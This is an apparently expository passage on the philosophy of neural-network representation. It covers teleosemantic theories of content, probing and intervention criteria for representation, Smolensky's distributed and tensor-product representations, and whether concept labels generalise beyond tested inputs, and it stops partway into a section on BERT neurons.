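According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function, in the biological sense. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but biologists say that only pumping is their function, because animals have hearts today as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. A heart therefore malfunctions if it can't pump, but not if it is quiet. Similarly, a state is in error when it occurs without the condition that its function requires.

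Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its function. Fred Dretske (1988) emphasised learning. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar when it hears a tone. Learning gives one of the rat's internal states control over the pressing because that state indicates the tone, so indicating the tone becomes its function. If the state later occurs in silence, it misrepresents. Ruth Millikan (1984) started from the part of the system that uses the state, and asked what conditions had to hold in the past for that part to do its job. Karen Neander started from the part that produces the state, and asked what it was selected to respond to.

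These approaches can assign different contents to the same state. Frogs snap at small moving things, apparently including cardboard cutouts shaped like worms. Scientists found the brain activity behind this decades ago, but Baker and colleagues report that people still debate whether its content is more like "frog food" or "small moving objects". Millikan's approach favours food, since snapping helped a frog's ancestors only when they caught something to eat. Neander's favours the visible features. So on Millikan's approach, a frog that snaps at cardboard has misrepresented the cardboard, while on Neander's the frog has correctly detected a small moving object in an unhelpful environment.

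Nicholas Shea (2018) allows that a function can come from several sources. As Harding (2023) summarises his view in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information helps to explain how the system performs a task. The task must be a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Whether the representation is correct then helps to explain why the system succeeded or failed.

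### Swampman and trained networks

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This "Swampman" behaves just like the original, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If content requires a history, Swampman's internal states aren't about anything, which many people find hard to accept.

As Landau and Keren point out, language models didn't evolve either. Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman has no settled contents, but argues that it can acquire them by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback. On his account, functions can also come from design. The curve detector whose weights Olah and colleagues set by hand could therefore have a function even though nobody trained it.

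Training gives most networks a history of the kind Shea requires. Let *u* be a unit's activation and *w* the weight from it to an output for the label "dog". Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to "dog", and let *y* be 1 if the picture has that label and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual loss function, a training step on one picture changes the weight by

Δ*w* = η(*y* − *p*)*u*

where η is a small positive number. If the unit is active, a picture labelled "dog" increases the weight and any other picture reduces it. The network comes to rely on the unit because of how often its activity went with the right label.

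Suppose the training data included wolves with their own label. Each time the unit was active on a wolf, training reduced its weight to the "dog" output, so the network relies on the unit despite its activity on wolves. This is a good reason to call that activity a mistake. If people had labelled both dogs and wolves "canine", activity on wolves would have increased the weight to the "canine" output and would count as correct. The unit could respond identically to every picture in both networks, even though their training histories would differ.

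A network's training history can also leave open whether a state represents "dog" or "dog or wolf". If the training data contained no wolves, every picture that increased the weight showed a dog, so every one also fitted the description "dog or wolf". Fodor made a similar objection to evolutionary theories of content. If all the small dark moving things in the frogs' environment are flies, natural selection can't favour frogs that catch flies over frogs that catch small dark moving things.

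Harding notes that developers train language models in stages with different objectives, and that people then give them tasks that no stage was designed for. A model may pick up such a task from examples in the prompt, and it's unclear whether this counts as stabilising a behaviour. Because the first stage trains the model to predict words, a state's function might be to indicate that the word "dog" is likely, and not that there is a dog. Mollo and Millière, whose proposal Harding discusses, suggest that later tuning encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world beyond the text.

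Despite these gaps, a historical theory gives a simple answer to one puzzle from the last section, in which Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm perfectly with untrained language models. On this theory, the models don't represent the algorithm's variables, however well an alignment map scores, since none of their weights are there because of anything they helped the model do. But if a trained network and a random one happened to have identical weights, every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. Researchers who have only the finished network can therefore test how it uses a state, but not why it came to use it that way.

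### What a state carries and what a system can use

The least demanding of Baker and colleagues' three notions of representation requires only information, meaning that the state depends statistically on what it represents. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Such a representation cannot be mistaken. For example, someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of an object, but their visual system carries as much information about the object's location as before.

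Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how little this notion says about a language model. They studied BERT, which gives each word in a sentence a list of numbers that also depends on the words around it. Such a list is called a contextual embedding. Let *T* be some property of a word, such as whether it's a noun or a verb. The information that an embedding *R* carries about *T* is

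I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the embedding.

BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence *S*, and processing can't add information about *T*. The embeddings therefore carry at most as much as the sentence. But if different sentences always have different embeddings, one could in principle work backwards from the embeddings to the sentence. That is processing too, so the sentence carries at most as much as the embeddings:

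I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = I(*T*; *S*)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The proof assumes only that BERT meets a uniqueness condition, similar to the one in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild. The proof would also apply to an untrained network that met it. If "BERT represents parts of speech" means only that its embeddings carry the information, we did not need to train a probe to know it.

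Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's embeddings should carry at least as much information, since the word can be identified from them. The researchers trained powerful probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, and in six of them the estimate of this information was no higher for BERT than for fastText. In Turkish, for example, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning to extract the information from limited training data, and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

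Baker and colleagues' second notion of representation addresses this by requiring the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. One way to measure the format is *usable information*, which Harding credits to Xu and colleagues (2020). The researcher specifies a family of decoders, such as linear probes, and measures how much information they can extract.

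The distributed code for dog, cat, car and truck from the start of this reference shows the difference. If the four objects are equally likely, neurons A to D carry one bit of information about whether the object is an animal, but a linear probe can use none of it. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(A + B − 1) and ReLU(C + D − 1). The first is 1 only for a dog and the second is 1 only for a cat, so their sum is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles. The layer adds no information, but a linear probe can now use the whole bit. Similarly, BERT's embeddings cannot carry more information than the sentence does, but they can make much more of it usable.

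How much information is usable depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for people who have the key. The retina carries information about which object someone is looking at, and the rest of that person's visual system can decode it, but a linear decoder can't. A researcher who wants to know what a layer represents *for the network* therefore needs decoders that resemble the later layers.

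Even then, the network may not use the information. When a person judges which way a field of dots is moving overall, their brain also carries information about the movement of individual dots, and some of this may not affect the judgement. On Baker and colleagues' third notion, a state is a representation only if the system uses it. They don't rank the three notions, because each suits different research. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed the notion they use in their own thinking higher on this scale than the one they use in their publications, and none did the reverse.

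### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, and shows how probes and interventions could test them. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information to perform a given task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding draws these criteria from widely shared ideas in the philosophy of cognitive science and calls them building blocks for a theory, not strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

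Suppose BERT has to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test for information, the researcher trains a probe to predict parts of speech from the model's activations. If the probe's average error on new inputs from the task is low enough, the activations meet the first criterion.

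Testing for use is harder because nobody can see how the later layers decode the activations. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them, and suggests restricting these to linear ones that are as small as their accuracy allows. If *h* is the list of activations, *g*(*h*) is the set of probabilities that a probe gives to the possible labels, and *a* is the intervention, then every suitable probe must become less certain:

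H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

For example, a probe that gives 99% to "noun" and 1% to "verb" has an uncertainty of 0.08 bits, which rises to 1 bit if the intervention makes the two equally likely. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. If the network's output then gets worse in a way that fits the property, the network was using the information.

The last condition matters because an intervention can change a model's output without changing whether it treats the subject as singular or plural. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and initially assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If an intervention on grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using the number of the subject. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the intervention has affected tense, and the model still treats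 the subject as singular.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes' predictions for "waltzes" move closer to the true label, "noun", without changing other properties. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

Researchers can only approximate these tests because they can't try every suitable probe or check every other property. Harding therefore suggests training several probes and comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size. A negative result may also mislead if other parts of the network perform the same function, as the 37 airplane units might. If two properties are too closely correlated to change separately, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

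The test for misrepresentation answers the disjunction problem only once somebody has specified a task. In the test, a researcher shows the network a picture of a wolf and sets the unit to the activation it normally has for pictures of neither dogs nor wolves. If the task is to tell dogs from wolves, this change should improve the output, which means that the unit had misrepresented the wolf as a dog. If the task is to recognise members of the dog family, the change should make the output worse, which means that the unit had represented the wolf correctly.

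### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects most to this dependence on a task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also between other places in the city. If we say only that the map represents the streets for the first journey, we haven't explained why it helps with the others. Yetman's own conditions require a state to carry information about a feature in a form that the system can exploit. Exploiting this information must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. The state must also be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

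This is a good reason to test a state on several tasks, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped "France" for "China". But Yetman accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment. A driver who takes every right turn might reach the school from anywhere in one city and get lost in another. A researcher who applies Yetman's conditions therefore still has to say which tasks and environments matter.

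Yetman also rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. Harding and Shea require that correct representations help explain success and incorrect ones help explain failure. But someone who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will consistently fail, and a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and gets everything else wrong will work well for a driver who stays on the highways. So accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure, because the result also depends on how the system uses the representation.

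The two maps show a weakness in Harding's test. Correcting a side street on the second map wouldn't help a driver who stays on the highways. Similarly, a network's activations may be inaccurate even if an intervention on them fails to improve its output. The criterion itself, however, requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and Harding says that errors usually, though not always, make performance worse. Yetman's example even depends on the map being able to misrepresent the side streets.

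Leaving out misrepresentation can also make it unclear what a unit represents. A unit that is active on dogs and wolves carries information about dogs and about the wider group, and it may contribute to robust behaviour towards both. It could then satisfy Yetman's conditions for both "dog" and "dog or wolf", and those conditions wouldn't settle whether its activity on a wolf is an error. Yetman argues that language models have representations, but acknowledges that the paper doesn't explain what determines their contents.

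### Choosing a task and a user

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem against a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). As models get larger and better, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when one processes text and another images. Huh and colleagues suggest this is because the models are all approximating the same underlying reality.

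To measure the likeness, researchers calculate how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, and compare the resulting table with another model's. Two models might each have nearly the same activations for a dog and a wolf, and very different ones for a car. Their tables could match perfectly without showing whether either model represents dogs, dogs or wolves, or fur. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They add that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

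Landau and Keren recommend studying what the activations enable a model to do on particular tasks. This requires a user as well as a task. Baker and colleagues define the user as whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task, so there is no need to imagine a little person inside the network who reads the activations. The user can be the whole system, part of it, or something outside it. For example, a bird that pretends to be injured exploits a predator's representation of the bird as easy prey.

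A state's content can depend on which later part of the network uses it. Suppose that the unit for dogs and wolves feeds into two later neurons. One contributes directly to the output "dog", so the unit's activity on a wolf pushes the network toward the wrong output. The other combines the unit's activity with signs of a wild setting to produce the output "wolf", which works only if the unit is active on wolves. The unit's content is "dog" for the first neuron but closer to "dog or wolf" for the second. The same issue arises with the "loving" direction in Sofroniew and colleagues' study. If later layers use it only to make a reply warmer, its activity on a message about a burglary isn't a mistake.

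If the user is the whole network, a researcher can specify its task without describing the steps between input and output. Treating one part of the network as the user also requires a level of description at which that part has its own job. Once the researcher has specified the user, its task and, where necessary, the level of description, they can't choose how general the content is, because the state's activity in response to a wolf either helps the user do its job or interferes with it. But if neither the task nor the training data ever separates dogs from wolves, there may be no fact about whether the state represents only dogs or both dogs and wolves.

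## The view that concept labels only approximate distributed activity

Some researchers doubt that a network represents the concept "dog" with the same state every time dogs come up. In the 1980s, some connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, suggested that the network's activity for dogs varies with the context. On their view, the network has a family of similar patterns, and the label "dog" is a useful but inexact summary of them.

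### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the best-known example in 1988. It began as a suggestion from Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism. To find a network's representation of coffee, take its activity for "cup with coffee" and subtract its activity for "cup without coffee". Smolensky imagined a network with units for features such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell, a brown liquid touching porcelain and an upright container with a handle. The subtraction removes the container and leaves the rest. (He would have preferred units for features too fine-grained to have names, but he thought these were enough to make the point.)

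What remains represents coffee in the context of a cup, since coffee elsewhere doesn't touch porcelain. One could equally start from "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee", and each would give a different pattern. Here is the cup pattern beside two others with made-up features (1 means active):

| Feature | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can | Coffee on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
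| Brown liquid, flat on top | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid, curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oval beans | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Touching metal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Growing on a branch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cup and can patterns share a smell, the can and tree patterns share the beans, and the cup and tree patterns share nothing. Smolensky calls this a family resemblance. He thinks the similarities affect the network's behavior because they lead later units to treat the patterns similarly. A conventional computer program gets this effect by using the same symbol for coffee every time.

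A researcher could still find a direction for coffee in this network by averaging the three patterns, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did to get their "afraid" direction. The average gives a weight of 2/3 to the burnt smell and the beans, and 1/3 to each of the other features. The value along this direction is 2 for coffee in a cup, 5/3 in a can, 1 on a tree and 0 for an empty cup. So we can't tell from a direction that is active in many contexts whether the network has one representation of coffee or several that partly overlap.

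Moving a pattern between contexts is a better test. If we add the coffee pattern from the can to the pattern for an empty cup, this network will represent a cup of dry beans, whereas a single reusable representation would give the right result in any context. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps come close to this test, and so many succeeded that the patterns can't be wholly unrelated. The failures might mean that the patterns vary with context, or that the swaps missed other places where the model held the same information.

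### Do the patterns have reusable parts?

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that networks have states that represent things. They object that connectionist theories don't give those states combinatorial structure, meaning parts that recur in different arrangements, as words do in sentences. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. This is easy to explain if people build both thoughts from the same parts, but hard if the thoughts are unrelated patterns. The coffee example seems to strengthen their objection, because a coffee pattern that changes with its surroundings isn't the same part each time it occurs.

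*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language-like system out of neurons, they have only described an implementation of the theory they meant to replace.

Smolensky replied that the argument works only against networks that give each concept its own unit. A distributed pattern for "cup with coffee" has a part for the cup and a part for the coffee, but the division is approximate because some features, such as "brown liquid touching porcelain", belong to the combination and not to either part alone.

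Smolensky had also worked out a scheme, the tensor product representation, in which the division is exact (*Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, 1987). It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each in a *role*, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. To put a filler in a role, we multiply every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list. The sum of the results for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

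Suppose that "cats" is (1, 1), "dogs" is (1, −1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

cats as subject + dogs as object = (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

dogs as subject + cats as object = (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

If we had just added the lists for the words, both sentences would have been (2, 0). We can recover the subject of the first sentence by halving the sum of the first two numbers and the sum of the last two, which gives (1, 1), or "cats". Halving the differences instead gives the object, (1, −1), or "dogs". These are weighted sums, so a later layer could compute them in one step.

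Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. When a written sentence contains the word "cats", the word is on the page whenever the sentence is. They argued that the parts of Smolensky's patterns don't have to be present when the patterns are, and that something absent can't cause anything or explain why thought is systematic. In the example, "cats as subject" would activate all four neurons on its own, but two of them are silent in (2, 0, 0, 2). Aydede's *Language of Thought* describes the central claim of replies like Smolensky's, that a network can have a combinatorial syntax without being a classical symbol system. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) was still arguing that the solution didn't work.

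The objection is correct that nobody could point to the neurons for "cats", but the part of the activity that represents "cats" may still make a difference. If we subtract "cats as subject" from (2, 0, 0, 2) and add "dogs as subject", a later layer that extracts the subject will get "dogs". Whether the original part was "really there" then depends on what counts as a cause. Researchers can test whether real networks allow such exchanges.

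### Testing language models for reusable parts

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, whose authors include Smolensky, reports such a test. The researchers choose a set of roles and train a tensor product model to reproduce a network's activations as closely as possible. The model has to represent each word with the same list of numbers in every role, and each role with the same list whatever word fills it. The researchers then replace the network's activations with the reproductions and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

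They started with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The best roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends. With these roles, the networks got the whole list right at least 97.3% of the time on average, for every combination of task and network design. Accuracy was poor when every letter had the same role, because the order was lost. Defining a letter's role by its neighbours also worked less well, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so the good results aren't just due to having more numbers to adjust.

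The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, a downloadable language model from OpenAI, on six tasks covering arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The researchers used roles such as "adjective describing the object" to replace the model's activations for the input at every layer. This reduced accuracy by an average of no more than 2.36 percentage points on any task.

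They also changed single parts. For the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of change, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Editing the activations at a word's own position was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless they edited other positions too, so information about structure seems to be spread more widely than information about which words are present.

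The researchers checked whether the network has a separate code for every pairing, with nothing in common between "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". They trained their tensor product model without certain pairings and then tested it on them. If the codes were unrelated, the model could only guess which word went where, and with three unseen pairings it would be right one time in six. For GPT-OSS, it did substantially better than guessing when there were several unseen pairings, on every task except arithmetic.

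This is good evidence against the idea that distributed patterns have no reusable parts. But the tasks would hardly show whether a model's pattern for "coffee" changes between cups and trees, because the score depends only on the final answer and most of the tasks depend on word position. A model can turn "The spy helped the poet" into "The poet was helped by the spy" without using anything it has learned about spies. The researchers also chose the roles themselves, and they point out that a reproduction can succeed with more detailed roles than the network uses, so the results don't identify which parts the network uses.

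Reusable parts also don't guarantee the ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain. In earlier work that the researchers discuss, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The researchers suggest that a network may learn a neat code only for the combinations in its training data. Raphaël Millière is more optimistic. In a talk at the Australian National University, he called the dilemma a false dichotomy, arguing that modern networks can combine distributed patterns systematically without merely implementing a classical system.

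The researchers favour a position they call limitivism, on which networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. As evidence, they trained a separate model to reconstruct a sentence from the activations at its full stop. Using the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this model reconstructed the entire sentence correctly 71% of the time from the real activations, but 96% of the time from the tensor product reproductions, even though it was never trained on the reproductions. So the real activations seem to contain an imprecise version of a structure that the reproductions make exact. The researchers don't know whether the differences are noise or something useful, such as the effects of context that Smolensky described in 1988.

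### A network with no separate place for each belief

The argument so far has been about activations, which change with every input. Another question is where a network stores what it has learned. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to classify sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified some new sentences correctly, including "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

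If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five other adjustable numbers. Ramsey and colleagues point out that many of these numbers contribute to each judgement, and that each number is used in judging many sentences. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no group of differences corresponded to the extra sentence.

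Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with how we normally talk about beliefs. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and the morning train isn't running, but the butler claims to have used both. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is an answer to whether he was thinking of the hotel, the train or both. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular judgement by the network.

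Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs in the ordinary sense. They think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, the fluid that was supposed to make things hot, which scientists gave up because nothing in the new theory of heat resembled it. When scientists gave up Ptolemy's astronomy, by contrast, they kept the planets. Smolensky had suggested a milder comparison, with classical mechanics, which is still accurate within limits even though quantum mechanics is more fundamental. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding between such comparisons is a judgement call.

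Smolensky's account of the past tense shows how knowledge stored in this way can depend on the other knowledge stored with it. Young children say "went", then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". In this account, the same connections handle every verb. They produce "went" reliably while the child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular. As the child learns many regular verbs, the connections that add "-ed" become so strong that the old ones can no longer produce "went" until further learning adjusts them. This pattern would be odd if children had stored a separate fact about "go".

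A network could use the same weights for every sentence and still produce a distinctive pattern in its hidden units whenever a sentence is about dogs. Most claims that a direction encodes a concept are about such patterns, so Ramsey and colleagues' argument counts less against them than against the claim that some part of a network stores a *fact*.

### Clusters of activity

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that we should look at how a network's activations group together, since networks with very different weights may group their inputs in similar ways. Shea developed this idea in 2007, proposing that in some networks the vehicle of a content is a cluster, a region of the space of possible activations where the patterns for similar inputs lie close together.

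Take a hidden layer with two neurons, in a network trained on three dogs and three cats:

- Dogs: (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.1), (0.8, 0.4)
- Cats: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.6), (0.3, 0.9)

The output layer has learned to answer "dog" when the first number is higher. A new dog produces (0.7, 0.3), and the network correctly answers "dog". This success would be puzzling if only the exact patterns from training had content, because (0.7, 0.3) was not among them. According to Shea, the hidden layer puts the new dog in the same region as the old ones, and the output layer treats the whole region alike. He argues that we need to give the cluster a content to explain how the network generalises.

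Clusters fit Smolensky's view well, since the activity patterns in a cluster can all be different. Ramsey and colleagues objected that two networks that have learned that dogs have fur may have nothing relevant in common. Clusters answer this objection, at least if each network's patterns for dogs fall in one region. A region also lasts when the input changes, as a belief should, whereas a single pattern disappears.

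But the clusters researchers find depend on which inputs they run and how close they require two patterns to be. If the first dataset contains no wolves, the dog cluster may turn out to be part of a larger cluster once somebody adds them. Some concepts may not form clusters at all. The ages in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment lie along a curve, which may have no gaps between one age and the next. A cluster for dogs also isn't the belief that dogs have fur, so this reply defends concepts more easily than beliefs.

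### Networks as idealised models

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) considers whole networks and uses "representation" in the sense more common among philosophers of science, in which a model represents something by resembling or corresponding to it, as a scale model of a bridge does. Neuroscientists and AI researchers, by contrast, usually call a state a representation because of what it does.

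Models differ in how many of their parts stand for something in the world. In a simple regression that predicts weight from height and age, nearly every term does. Physicists have also modelled fluids as particles that jump between points on a grid in discrete steps. This reproduces the large-scale flow, but real fluids have no grid, so interpreting the model part by part would lead to false conclusions about them. Duede thinks we should treat deep networks like the fluid model. Their inputs and outputs stand for particular things, but we have no general reason to think that the units, layers and weights in between do. On this view, the network as a whole represents its subject in a highly idealised way.

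This claim is about what the evidence justifies, so new evidence could change it. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps are evidence about what a direction does, which isn't Duede's question. Wurgaft and colleagues' circle of weekdays is more relevant because the order of the points matches the order of the days, so something inside the network corresponds to part of its subject. But Duede thinks a fine-grained representation would let us interpret a large proportion of the units and weights, and one such case falls well short of that.

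Smith's criticism of the "strong" feature hypothesis, mentioned earlier, is aimed at a similar view. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that many directions represent something recognisable, but he doubts that a long enough list of them would completely describe a network. Some directions might be like the counter in a computer program, which tracks how many times a step has been repeated. We can't understand a counter by looking at the inputs that go with it, because its meaning comes from the program around it.

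Smith also borrows a distinction between explicit and tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, and tacitly if it behaves in accordance with the rule but has no such part. A chess program might look up how knights move in an internal description, but it still needs a way to apply that description. If this always required another description, the program could never start, so at some point it must behave correctly without consulting one. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because of the results of a very long search, without any internal state that represents the reason.

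Readers of Smith's essay asked how anyone could test this. One said that current methods can't distinguish a network that doesn't work by features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith suggested looking for a structure that clearly does something in the network but doesn't fit the feature model, and pointed to the circle of weekdays. Another reader suggested that the ordinary layers of neurons in a language model were already counterexamples. Smith replied that, under the theory of superposition, whatever such layers do beyond handling features is something like noise. The hypothesis is then testable in principle, because noise shouldn't help the network get the right answer.

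### When an approximate description is real

Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" offers a middle position on whether concepts are real if their labels are only approximate. He thinks a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description has exceptions. His main example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Some groups of squares, called gliders, keep their shape as they move diagonally. Predicting the grid by tracking gliders is much faster than calculating every square, but the predictions are sometimes wrong, for instance when a glider hits something. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way, whether or not each one has its own place in the brain, because attributing them is such an efficient way to predict what people do.

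We can apply this to the unit that was active on 90 of 100 dogs, 80 of 100 wolves and 8 of 800 other pictures. Imagine telling someone which of the 1,000 pictures activated it, given that they can already recognise dogs and wolves and know how many pictures of each kind activated it. The cost is the number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, needed to pick out the right set of pictures:

| Description | Bits needed |
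|---|---|
| A plain list of the 178 active pictures | about 671 |
| "Dog", plus the exceptions | about 455 |
| "Dog or wolf", plus the exceptions | about 180 |

(Stating the label adds a small amount.) Both labels pick out a real pattern by Dennett's standard, but "dog or wolf" picks out a better one. Someone who prefers brevity and accepts more mistakes could still say "dog". So the level of generality is partly a choice, but how well each label fits the unit's responses is a fact about the unit and the pictures.

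This is more demanding than equating the concept with the list of pictures that activate a unit, because a label must save space. It is less demanding than requiring a separate part for each concept, so the coffee patterns could qualify if "coffee" summarises them efficiently. The data can also include what happens when researchers change a unit's activation. A label that fits the inputs but predicts the wrong effects will then have many exceptions and save little space.

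The weakness of the proposal is that the length of a description depends on the language. English has a short word for dogs but no common word for "dog or wolf but not fox". If a network relies on some texture that people have never named, an English description of it could be longer than the list, although the texture might be very simple to describe in terms of the network's activations. A researcher who uses Dennett's test therefore has to choose which vocabulary to use when measuring the length of a description.

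## Do concept claims hold on inputs that were not tested?

The label "dog or wolf" summarizes how a unit responded to 1,000 pictures. People who say that the unit *encodes* "dog or wolf" usually also expect it to be active on the next photograph of a dog, and perhaps on a cartoon of one. The five views differ on whether to expect this.

On the input-distribution view, a claim applies only to the dataset it was tested on, so a new dataset may need a new label. If concepts are directions that the network has learned, the right label should fit on every input, and a label that fails on new data was already wrong. If concepts are variables in an algorithm, a variable should keep its role whenever the network runs that algorithm, which may not be on every input. Theories based on use allow a state to be active on the wrong inputs, since it can misrepresent, but they predict that the rest of the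 network will keep treating that activity in the same way. If labels only approximate distributed activity, they should fit less and less well as the context changes.

### Guessing from a sample

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists first tried to explain object recognition through single cells that respond selectively to one kind of object, such as faces, and later turned to the information that many cells carry jointly.

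The best-known selective cells were reported in a 2005 study by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. They showed each patient about 90 pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks. One cell responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such cells concept cells.

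Does the first cell stand only for Jennifer Aniston? Suppose a cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a person can recognise, and experimenters show the person *n* of those things, chosen at random.

1. The probability that the cell responds to none of them is (1 − *a*)ⁿ.
2. The probability that it responds to exactly one is *na*(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. If *a* is 0.005 and *n* is 100, these probabilities are 61% and 30%, which leaves 9% for two or more.
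4. So among the cells that respond to anything, 30 out of every 39, or about 77%, respond to only one thing.
5. If the person recognises 20,000 things, each of these cells actually responds to 100 of them.

A cell that responds to 100 things will therefore usually look as if it responds to one. The number of responsive cells also suggests that cells respond to more than one thing. If each cell responded to only one thing in 20,000, a set of 100 pictures would have a 0.5% chance of including it, and experimenters would find about five responsive cells in every thousand. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found responses in more than a tenth of their roughly 1,000 recordings.

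In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues used data of this kind to estimate that a cell responds to about half a percent of the things a person recognises. For an adult who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is 50 to 150. The estimate is rough because the pictures weren't a random sample, since many showed people and places the patients knew well, and because electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire.

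Artificial networks are much easier to sample. If a unit is inactive on all of *n* random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about 3/*n* of the inputs from that source, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. Even if the unit is inactive on 10,000 random texts, this bound still allows it to be active on nearly 300,000 texts in a billion.

This reasoning works only if the new inputs come from the same source as the sample. If the source has no pictures of wolves, we learn nothing about how the unit responds to wolves, no matter how many pictures we take from it.

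### Changing the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's label can fail badly on sentences from a different dataset. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and listed the ten sentences from each dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

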